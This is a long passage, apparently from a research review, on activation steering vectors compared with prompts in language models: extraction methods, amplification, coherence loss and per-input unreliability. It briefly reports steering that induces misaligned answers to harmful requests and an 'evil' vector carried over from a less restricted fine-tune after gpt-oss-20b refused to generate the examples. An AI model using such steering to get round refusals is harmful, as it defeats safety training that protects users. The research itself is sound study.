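| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

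Difference in means, in the first row, does far worse than the prompt. Much of the shortfall comes from the extraction method and from steering at only one layer, so it doesn't show that adding a constant vector can't do what a prompt does. The second row also uses a constant vector at one layer, but a different extraction method raises the score by 14 to 29 points. Letting the strength vary adds another 9 to 25 points, while keeping it constant and steering at every layer adds 35 to 41. Once every layer has its own vector, varying the strength makes little consistent difference.

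Adding constant vectors at several layers is still more flexible than adding just one. A vector added at layer 5 changes what layer 6 computes, including which tokens its attention heads attend to, so the combined effect in later layers can vary between tokens even though each layer's vector is the same for every token.

The trained vector's advantage over difference in means is also consistent with the result about averages. The average of the Δᵢ gives the smallest squared error at the layer where the researcher adds it, but the training counted errors at later layers too. The persona vector isn't the average of the Δᵢ, because the two sides of its subtraction use different replies.

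The gap is much smaller if the developer accepts less coherent text. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at a coherence of 80, difference in means scored 46, 50 and 75 in the three models. The 75 was in Qwen, where the constant vector trained at one layer scored slightly lower, at 72.

The trait scores don't separate the disposition from incidental features, because each trained method imitated whatever the prompt did.

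### How close the imitations come

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the activations directly. For each method they computed a relative error,

‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(method)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a method that does nothing. In the four-token example, the constant vector of strength 3 has a relative error of √(48/84), or about 0.76, taken over all four tokens together. It removes only a quarter of the error even though it is the best constant vector available.

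For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the methods that steer at one layer had errors above 1 at that layer, meaning that the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers the error fell below 1 and the pattern of strong and weak effects across tokens began to resemble the prompt's, so these layers partly correct an unnatural change. The methods that steer at every layer, including the constant one, had much lower errors.

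The persona data's five instructions for sycophancy were compared with each other to judge what counts as a low error. From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer method with varying strength was closer to a prompt than the other wordings of that prompt were.

Some of this is expected, because the method learned from replies under all five instructions. It should therefore end up near the middle of them, and the middle of a scattered group is closer to each member than the members are to each other. (If each prompt's effect were a common part plus an independent deviation, two prompts would differ by about 1.4 times the typical deviation from the common part.) The comparison also shows that two instructions that both produce sycophancy have clearly different effects on the same text, so much of any one prompt's effect inside the model is specific to its wording. The part that all five wordings share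 is a better candidate for the disposition, although it may include incidental features too.

Different vectors can also match the prompt's activations closely. The constant and varying-strength methods both came close to the prompt when they steered at every layer, but their vectors had low cosine similarity to each other, even in layers where both produced accurate activations. Single-layer vectors were nearly at right angles to the all-layer ones. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a vector that matches the prompt's activations at a layer need not show how the prompt works there. To study how it works, they recommend replacing the prompt's contribution at one layer at a time while leaving the prompt active at all the others.

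### Concepts and formats

Prompts used to clearly outperform steering vectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that prompting beat all of them, with fine-tuning second. Heyman and Vandeputte ran their methods on the benchmark's two sets of 500 concepts. A judge gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, answers the question and is fluent, and the final score is their harmonic mean. A single low rating lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0 instead of 1.5.

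| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Heyman and Vandeputte's steering outscored prompting in both models. In the smaller model, the steered responses mentioned the concept more but answered the question less well. Compared with the prompt, the best method raised the concept rating from 0.72 to 1.06 and lowered the relevance rating from 1.76 to 1.43, with fluency almost unchanged. In the 9B model, relevance fell less, from 1.86 to 1.74. Fine-tuning has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 on Gemma 2 2B for LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.

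The concepts in AxBench are mostly things a text can be about or contain, so a high score is weak evidence about dispositions. A model that kept mentioning caution without changing its advice could score quite well.

Steering imitated the prompt least well on instructions about format, such as writing the answer in JSON or leaving out commas. Across four models, replies to the prompt followed such instructions 62% to 86% of the time. With a trained constant vector at one layer, the rate was 11% to 19%, hardly better than with no steering in most of the models. Letting the strength vary over the reply at the same layer raised the rate to 55% to 66%. Where in the reply the steering is applied therefore matters a great deal for format, which makes sense when the instruction is to end with a particular phrase. These comparisons kept the overall coefficient at 1, so a stronger constant vector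 might have done somewhat better.

Even the varying-strength method assumes a single direction, and that assumption failed for several types of instruction. For these instructions, training barely reduced the mismatch with the prompt's activations. The methods did better when they were trained to reproduce the prompted reply without having to match those activations.

Some instructions also contain a quantity, such as a request for three sections, and a single vector for "sections" can't specify how many. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types of instruction with such details, the all-layer method with varying strength beat the prompt in three of the four models. Similarly, a vector might make the adviser careful about money in general but may not supply the number in "keep six months of expenses in reserve."

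### Changing how the model groups its inputs

A prompt's effect can also vary between questions. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two different prompts. In one case, the model read 1,920 short stories, and the prompt asked for either the topic of each story or the emotion it expressed. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the input, then looked for one rule that would turn every activation under the first prompt into the corresponding one under the second.

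Researchers tested increasingly complex rules for how activations change between two prompts. The simplest rule adds a constant vector, and the best choice is the difference between the mean activations for the two prompts. The next rule also rotates and rescales the whole set of activations. Further rules stretch each axis separately, apply any linear map, or apply a small neural network. Across three language models and three models that also process images, the constant vector explained the largest share of the change between prompts.

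Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the distances between them. When the question was about emotion, the models' activations for stories with the same emotion moved closer together, which no constant vector can do at the layer where it is added. Cheng and Kriegeskorte needed a general linear map to approximate this change. They then inserted the transformed activations into the model at one layer while keeping the original prompt. The constant vector alone moved the answers substantially towards the second task, and each more complex transformation moved them further.

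A cautious adviser may need a rearrangement of this kind. To respond well, the model has to group the questions about the restaurant investment, the two medicines and the missing database backup together as risky, and treat the one about the capital of France differently. If the prompt does this by moving the representations of risky questions closer together, a difference-in-means vector misses that part of the change, though later layers may still respond differently to risky questions after the vector is added. Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied instructions to answer a particular question, so it isn't certain that prompts for a character trait or prompts made of examples act in the same way.

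### When steering one token can replace a prompt token

All these comparisons are empirical. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when steering can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. They start with the smallest case, a single attention head and a one-token prompt placed after the user's question. Steering leaves out that token and instead changes the activation of the question's last token.

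If a is a token's weight, before the head scales the weights to sum to one, and c is the information copied from that token, usually called its value, the head's output is

o = Σ aⱼcⱼ / Σ aⱼ

The attention weight depends on a query, which the head computes from the attending token, and a key, which it computes from the token being attended to. The value depends only on the token being attended to.

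Suppose the last token of the question has weight 1 and value 0, and the extra prompt token has weight 3 and value 4. Together they add 4 to the bottom of the fraction and 1×0 + 3×4 = 12 to the top. If steering gives the question's last token a weight of 4 and a value of 3, that token alone adds the same 4 and 12, so the head's output is identical. In general, to match the two tokens' combined effect, the steered token needs the sum of their weights and the weighted average of their values.

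Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if moving the activation in some direction changes the token's attention weight for this query but not the token's value. The vector is the sum of two parts. One moves the activation towards that of the prompt token, far enough to get the value right, and the other moves it in the extra direction to correct the weight.

However, the vector depends on the query, and each new token of the reply has its own query. Suppose a later token's query gives the prompt token a weight of 6 and leaves the other weight at 1. The pair now contributes a total weight of 7 and an average value of 24/7, or about 3.4. The steered token's value is still 3, because it doesn't depend on the query, so the steered token no longer reproduces the pair's contribution.

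The match is guaranteed to hold for a new query only if the change from the old query preserves both the relative weights of the original pair and the factor by which steering multiplied the token's weight. Each condition rules out one direction of change, so in a head with 128-dimensional queries, the query can change in at least 126 dimensions without breaking the match. If the query moves in other directions, the error is at most proportional to how far it moves.

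Each additional prompt token can rule out another direction, because its weight must also stay in the right proportion to the others. A prompt of 20 tokens could reduce the 128 dimensions to 107, and a prompt of 127 tokens could leave none. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using its real attention computation, including some steps that the proofs leave out. As the prompt grew, the number of free dimensions fell and the mismatch between prompting and steering tended to increase. Steering more tokens with the same vector didn't improve the match and generally made it worse.

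The theorem covers one head at one layer. A real layer has many heads, and the same steering vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which a vector can match either head alone, but no single vector matches both. Their proof also holds all other activations fixed, but in a running model, steering one layer changes the next layer's input. The proof therefore doesn't show that a vector can reproduce the effect of even a one-word prompt in a whole model. The vectors they built for a safety prompt did point partly in the same direction as difference-in-means vectors for safety.

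A steering vector can't be expected to match a prompt's effect exactly over a whole reply. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered model's activations almost surely match those of no prompt, and that a vector chosen to force a match at one token fails at the next. Activations vary continuously and there are only countably many prompts, so almost any change to the activations misses all of them. The result doesn't rule out a close match.

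### Steering only the first token

Zhu and Zhu then applied ordinary difference-in-means vectors only at the last token of the prompt. Compared with steering throughout the reply, this often kept much of the effect across four models and five tasks, and the models did better on general test questions. In one example, the steered model began its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering at that one token also affected how models wrote the final answer to a mathematics problem, even after they had worked through the whole solution.

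They give two possible explanations but don't test which is correct. The push may change a lasting internal state, something like a belief about what kind of reply this is. Or it may only change the first few words, which the model then reads and continues in the usual way.

Suppose steering makes the adviser model open with "Before you commit any money". The rest of the reply may be cautious because of those words. In that case, the vector has produced a cautious opening but no general carefulness. A researcher could test this by giving the unsteered model the same opening and scoring the advice that follows. If that advice is just as cautious, the opening accounts for the caution in the steered reply.

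## What happens when the vector is amplified

When a steering vector has too little effect, the usual next step is to raise its coefficient. Tripling the caution vector from the two-axis example, v = (2, 1.5), gives 3v = (6, 4.5), which has the same ratio of caution to style.

Without a system prompt, the restaurant question puts the model at (6, 1). Adding half of v takes it to (7, 1.75), the same place the cautious prompt takes it, because v runs all the way from the reckless activation to the cautious one. Adding 3v takes it to (12, 5.5). Suppose that, over all possible prompts, caution ranges from 0 to 14 and style stays within 2 units of its usual value of 1. A caution of 12 is then unusual but possible, whereas a style of 5.5 is far outside the range that any prompt produces. A pure caution vector, (6, 0), would have taken the model to (12, 1), which is within both ranges. The incidental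 part of a vector can therefore limit how far a developer can amplify the part she wants.

Amplifying a vector, even a pure one, moves the activations further along one line, which may not produce more of the disposition. A mildly cautious adviser suggests keeping six months of expenses in reserve. A very cautious one might ask about debts, or want a lawyer to read the lease. If the model represents these as different kinds of advice, the activations for mild, moderate and extreme caution lie on a curve, and a straight line through the first two misses the third.

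Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt exactly matches steered activations, but their proof applies at any nonzero strength, so it doesn't show the strength at which amplification starts to cause problems.

### Measuring the dose

A coefficient of 3 has no fixed meaning. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the length of activations grew roughly exponentially with depth in every model it covered, so the same vector with the same coefficient is a much bigger push in an early layer than in a late one. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

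relative dose = ‖αv‖ / typical ‖h‖

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), on steering prose between calm and storm, uses a similar measure. It tests eight doses from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high doses, but the text became less coherent at the higher doses.

### Why the response isn't a straight line

Later layers can dampen the effect of a small change to the activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", where a small change to a natural activation at an early layer makes little difference near the end of the model. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) described regions of activation space that lead to very similar outputs. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the shift in activations from steering a single layer disappeared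 within a few layers, and behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. A developer who sees no effect at a low coefficient may therefore see a large one above some threshold.

A linear prediction of the layer's response becomes less accurate as the vector is amplified. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that the prediction error grows with the square of the shift, so doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the error.

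Normalisation causes a further distortion. Each layer rescales the activations in the residual stream to a standard size before it processes them. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors added at layer 24 of a mathematics model worked less well than those added at the next layer, and inserting the vector just after the next layer's normalisation removed most of the difference.

At extreme strengths, normalisation makes the activations for different questions nearly identical. Suppose that the restaurant question sits at (6, 1), the question about the capital of France sits at (0, 1), and normalisation scales every activation to length 1. Without steering, the results are clearly different, at (0.99, 0.16) and (0, 1). With 100v added, they are (0.81, 0.59) and (0.80, 0.60), both close to the direction of v. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau,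 2026) proves more generally that if the vector is added at every position, the model's output comes to depend only on the vector, and not on the prompt, as the coefficient grows without limit.

This extreme also helps show what a vector contains. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words for an "evil" vector included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly", and those for a "humorous" vector included "comedic" and "hilarious". These are mostly words for describing evil and humour. Funny people seldom say "hilarious", and people with evil intentions have good reason to avoid "murderous". The "impolite" vector produced some words that describe rudeness ("disrespectful") and some that a rude person might use ("stupid"). So these vectors seem to contain the topic of the trait, and perhaps also the trait itself. This is weaker evidence about their effects at ordinary strengths, when the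 prompt still matters.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse the range in between using a much simplified language model in which a concept is a set of words. As the coefficient rises, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of most individual words rise and then fall, while those of a few keep rising and eventually dominate. The model's prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of the coefficient at first, so weak steering adds little error. Eleven real models mostly showed the same patterns, but in some cases punctuation marks became the likeliest next tokens and the concept's probability no longer followed an S-shaped curve.

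### Adding examples and steering together

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the S-shape as a change of belief. They suppose that a model infers a latent concept, something the text never states, such as "this character is a psychopath". Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes how plausible the concept was to begin with. If p is the model's belief in the concept, the two add up in its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

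log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the starting belief, α is the steering coefficient, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of examples, and γ and k set how fast their effect accumulates. Since k is below 1, each new example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues define p as the probability that the model answers in line with the concept.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. The probability of an answer that fits the concept is then:

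| Examples | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 adds less than 2 percentage points with no examples and 38 points with 16. The vector shifts the log-odds equally in both cases, but with 16 examples the model is close to the tipping point. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a vector is especially strong.

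The crossover point is the number of examples at which p reaches 50%:

N* = (−(b + aα) / γ)^(1/k)

In this example it falls from 36 without steering to 16 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 2.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas it normally rejects, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 examples of a user asking whether a statement was something it would say, each with the answer that fitted the persona. It then answered a new question with yes or no. Bigelow and colleagues varied the steering strength and the number of examples, averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples, and fitted the four constants for each persona. They tested the formula by predicting results at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured crossover points was 0.97 in Llama, 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5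 7B.

That is a good fit for a formula with four constants, but it holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. With very strong steering, the answers fell back to about 50% even after many examples, as if the model were guessing. The formula was also fitted to averages, so it may not describe any single conversation.

Within that range, a given amount of steering substitutes for a predictable number of examples, which supports the idea that a prompt and a vector can move the same belief. This doesn't prove the idea, because two separate influences on the choice between "yes" and "no" could also add up in the log-odds without acting on a shared belief.

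The results also don't show which of the model's beliefs changes. Half of the statements called for a yes and half for a no, which rules out a general tendency to say yes. But the model could come to believe that it is a psychopath, that it is playing a villain, or that it should give whatever answer most people would condemn. The formula also predicted results well (r = 0.96) when Bigelow and colleagues had the model learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, even though a labelling rule is not a disposition. In the adviser's case, the curve would look the same if examples and steering both strengthened the belief that "replies here contain a lot of hedging".

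Mishra and colleagues object that, by their proof, steering and examples can't be equivalent. The proof holds for activations, but different internal states can lead to the same answers. The objection therefore limits what we can infer from the formula about mechanism, but doesn't undermine its predictions about behaviour.

### Which traits respond

Traits differ a lot in how they respond to a higher coefficient. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, built vectors for ten personality traits with Anthropic's recipe. A judge model scored the steered responses from 0 to 100. Five of the ten show the range:

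| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The scores for "outgoing" and "nervous" rise steadily. "Dependable" and "calm" score near the top of the scale before any steering, so amplifying the vector can barely raise them. The score for "self-interested" rises little. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but a vector that had captured little self-interest would produce similar scores.

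*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering 53 traits in two models, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers raised the coefficient from 0 to 2.5 and sorted the traits into three classes. A "natural" trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is "intractable" if it starts below 70 and gains less than 10, or if the recipe fails to produce a usable vector.

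In Qwen3 8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. The recipe failed for another trait, "evil", in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples that the recipe needs. When Zeng and colleagues took an evil vector from a less restricted fine-tuned version and added it to the original model, the average evil score reached 62, with wide variation between responses. A trait can therefore look intractable because the recipe failed.

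All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on conspicuous styles. "Hyperbolic" gained the most in both models (42 and 46 points), and "impolite" and "hallucinating" each gained about 40 points in Qwen3 8B.

For a few traits, amplifying the vector lowered the trait's score. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the "humorous" vector lowered the humour score by 27 points, and adding the "empathy" vector lowered the empathy score by 8. These figures compare only the two ends of the range of strengths, averaged over several layers, so the humour score may have risen at low strengths before falling. Zeng and colleagues classed both traits as natural, and a trait that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. They also didn't test random vectors, so any vector of that size could have caused the same drops.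 Finally, gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses, though on three traits in a third model its scores followed a similar pattern to those of GPT-4.1-mini.

### Two vectors at once

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3 8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, adding both vectors at full strength in one layer. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points from its best score when steered alone. In the remaining 40, both fell by more than 20 points.

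All 40 of these collapses involved two steerable traits. When either trait was natural, at least one of the two always survived. The vectors in the collapsed pairs were more alike on average than those in the successful pairs, with a mean cosine of 0.24 compared with 0.13. The collapses weren't mainly between opposites, and included "angry" with "evil" and "evil" with "sycophantic".

Part of the explanation may be that two vectors pointing in similar directions add up to a longer one, which takes the model further from its normal activations. But the difference in cosine makes the sum only about 5% longer if the vectors have equal lengths, so length probably isn't the full explanation. It also wouldn't explain why natural traits make a pair less likely to fail, unless their vectors are shorter. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a caution vector and a friendliness vector that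 each work alone will together produce a friendly, cautious adviser.

### Trait against coherence

Strong steering badly degrades the text. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B at coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, the trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. Over all trials, steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and were much less relevant to the question. That average probably includes strengths no developer would choose, so it overstates how much careful steering harms the text.

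*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that the trait kept rising with the coefficient, with no such peak. But it left out every setting that raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 50%. This could easily hide the part of the curve where the trait falls.

Coherence can also decline steeply as the strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5 27B on 313 harmful requests, with vectors added at 16 layers at once. At a strength of 1, all 313 responses passed a coherence threshold and only one counted as misaligned. At a strength of 3, 63 responses were coherent, and at 5, four were. A low rate of misaligned responses therefore reflects normal behaviour at low strengths but incoherent output at high strengths.

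The judges' scores are consistent with more mechanical measures. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding the same vector everywhere in Qwen3.6 27B moved the activations further as the coefficient grew. At high coefficients, prediction error rose as the judge's coherence ratings fell.

Raj suggests setting a limit on the damage and steering as strongly as that limit allows. For seven behaviours in four models, he chose the coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping estimated losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then checked each choice on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 choices still worked and stayed within it. With a 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 did, partly because such small losses are hard to measure.

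At the 3-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on a set of school mathematics problems that the budget didn't cover. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by an average of 6.6%, with larger increases at higher relative doses.

In free writing, some vectors also had a similar effect whether they were added or subtracted. The sycophancy vector worked as intended, with sycophancy scoring 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4 when the vector was subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when it was added. Hallucination, on the same scale, scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether Raj added the hallucination vector or subtracted it. Adding and subtracting the vector are alike only in moving the model away from its normal activations, which may be enough to make it less accurate. The change is small and comes from 24 prompts per model, but it is a reason not to treat a rise in a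 trait score as proof that the vector contains the trait.

### Why caricature scores well

A caricature can score well on both the trait and coherence, because gibberish lowers coherence scores but exaggeration may not. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may rate steering as more successful when responses are exaggerated than when they are subtle and realistic, because the trait is easier to detect.

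Suppose that at a low coefficient the chatbot replies, "Keep six months of expenses back and read the lease before you decide." At a higher one it replies, "I must urge the utmost caution. Every investment carries grave risks, and one can never be too careful!" The second reply is fluent and full of warnings, so a judge rating how cautious it sounds might well score it higher, but it doesn't tell her what to do with her savings. In the two-axis example, tripling the vector added 4.5 units of style, which a judge could easily count as caution.

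*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human ratings, but people answering the same question would probably reward the same exaggeration. Comparing methods at equal coherence, as Heyman and Vandeputte do, doesn't remove the problem either, because the second reply is coherent. A better measure for the adviser would be how much of her savings the model tells her to invest.

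## Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Most of the results so far are averages over many questions, so a caution vector with a good average could still make the model bolder about the restaurant while making it more careful about the medicines.

### Steering one question at a time

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how much a vector's effect varies between inputs. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, covering topics such as political views, personality and the wish to avoid shutdown. Each question has two options, labelled A and B, one of which fits the target behaviour. In many datasets the options are "Yes" and "No".

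For each dataset they ran the training questions once with the matching answer filled in and once with the other answer, and took the difference in means at the answer token. They then added this vector while the model answered new questions, at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. At each coefficient they recorded

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m against the coefficient. Suppose m for the restaurant question is −2, −1 and 0 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. Its steerability is 1. If m for the medicine question is 1, 0.5 and 0, its steerability is −0.5, which makes it an anti-steerable input, one on which the vector pushes behaviour the wrong way. The model may still choose the matching answer on such an input,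 just by a smaller margin.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset and was negative for some inputs in each. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. In some, such as a dataset about taking a small reward now over a larger one later, the inputs fell into two clusters, and sometimes one cluster had negative steerability.

### The letter of the answer

Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up something other than the behaviour. They checked whether it mattered if the answer matching the behaviour was A or B, and if it was "Yes" or "No". They had balanced both in the training data, so neither should have mattered, but vectors often worked much better for one letter or word than for the other. A vector for accepting neutral changes to one's goals worked better when the matching answer was B, and one for a model's awareness of being a language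 model worked better when it was A. These two factors explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

This differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which changes m by the same amount at every coefficient and so doesn't affect the slope.

Suppose a vector raises m by 1 through its effect on the behaviour, and also raises the logit of B by 2 relative to A. Then m rises by 3 when the matching answer is B and falls by 1 when it is A. If each letter is the matching answer on half of the inputs, the average change is +1, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

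Balancing the training data should cancel the average difference between the letters A and B in the activations, but later layers may still turn part of the remaining vector into a preference for one letter. So a feature that cancels in the subtraction can still show up in the vector's effect.

A similar problem could affect the adviser, even though free text has no answer letters. If the caution vector partly pushes towards "No", it will make the adviser more cautious when the user asks "Should I put all my savings into this?" and less cautious when she asks "Should I keep some money back?"

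### Seven ways to build the vector

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts solve the problem on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of the same kind. They compared seven types of prompt, each containing one, two or all three of these ingredients: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 questions and measured how much m changed on 500 others when the coefficient rose from 0 to 1.

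All seven prompt types raised m on average, and none was clearly the best. About a third of the inputs were anti-steerable. This share ranged from 29% to 43% between prompt types and from 3% to 50% between datasets, so the choice of behaviour mattered much more than the choice of prompt type. The vectors themselves differed considerably between prompt types, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors for the same behaviour.

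Braun extended this work in a master's thesis, which also compares the prompt types input by input. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. Results for individual inputs were far less consistent, with negative correlations between some pairs of prompt types. An input that one vector pushes the wrong way may therefore respond well to another vector for the same behaviour.

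Braun concludes that the unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts probably can't fix it. That is plausible for the differences between datasets, but it fits the individual inputs less well, because which inputs fail depends on the prompts. All seven prompt types also used the same questions, so a badly written set of questions would have hurt all of them. Badly written questions could also explain why Tan and colleagues found that datasets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen (rank correlation 0.77).

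The average effects seem to be real. Raj found that vectors for seven behaviours had much larger effects than random vectors of the same length or vectors built from shuffled labels. The effects on one set of questions also closely predicted those on another, with a rank correlation of 0.945. A developer can therefore know a vector's average effect fairly precisely and still not know which way it will shift the model's answer to the next question.

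### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether a vector will work. One is agreement among the training differences. If δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in contrast pair i, and v is the steering vector, then

agreement = average of (δᵢ·v) / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

This is the average cosine between v and the differences used to compute it. It is 1 if every pair differs in the same direction and near 0 if the directions have little in common.

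The other is separation along the vector. The researcher measures each training activation along v and computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average readings on the two sides and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the cautious side averages 7 and the reckless side 5, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and the two sides barely overlap. A standard deviation of 4 gives a d′ of 0.5, and they overlap almost completely.

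Across the 36 datasets, both measures correlated significantly with larger effects and with fewer anti-steerable inputs. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same in six newer models and 38 datasets. Agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance on both sides, and this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82. Across all the models, the ratio's correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset, so it also helps to predict which layer will work best.

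Part of the link may come from the vector's length. When training differences point in different directions, they cancel in the average and leave a short vector. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, this ratio is 1 divided by the agreement, so the agreement is about 0.5 in the first group and under 0.25 in the second. A coefficient of 1 therefore adds a shorter vector in the less steerable datasets, which would weaken the effect even if the direction were just as good. A short vector is less likely to explain why so many inputs move the wrong way, so the link with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence that the direction itself is worse.

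The differences between paired prompts can also agree closely without producing a better steering vector. In the thesis, instructions in the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs were enough to give nearly the same vector as the full set, with a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets. But these vectors steered no better than the others. This is probably because the same two instructions come before every question, so they add the same difference to every pair, including any difference in wording or tone. The persona-vector recipe also reuses a few instructions across many questions, so high agreement among the differences behind a caution vector would be weak evidence that the vector had captured caution.

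Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the measures on artificial activations for which they knew the true direction. Agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio both rose with the cosine between the vector and the true direction, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91. But in these activations, only the true direction differed systematically between the two sides. With real prompts, hedging may differ as consistently as caution does, and a vector that mixes the two could score well on both measures.

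### The study that found no link

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and success across 50 behaviours. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the correlations of around 0.7 in the other studies. However, the studies measured different things.

Bas and Novak measure separation as the difference between the positive and negative sides, without dividing by the spread. They describe it once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. A difference in trait scores wouldn't measure geometry, and a difference in activations can be inflated by noise. In the earlier example of averaging over pairs, the true vector had a length of 2.5. The measured vector would typically have a length of about 8 with ten pairs and 2.6 with 1,000, so the noisier ten-pair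 vector would show the larger separation. This matches Bas and Novak's results, in which the raw difference shrank and steering improved as they added examples.

They also measured success as the trait score after steering, whereas Tan and colleagues measured the change that steering causes. In the personality study by Feng and colleagues, steering hardly changed the already high score for "calm", so it succeeded by the first measure and failed by the second. Such cases are common. In Zeng and colleagues' audit of Qwen3 8B, the nine traits for carrying out tasks, which also started high, gained an average of only 3.8 points, while the 19 general traits gained 21.4.

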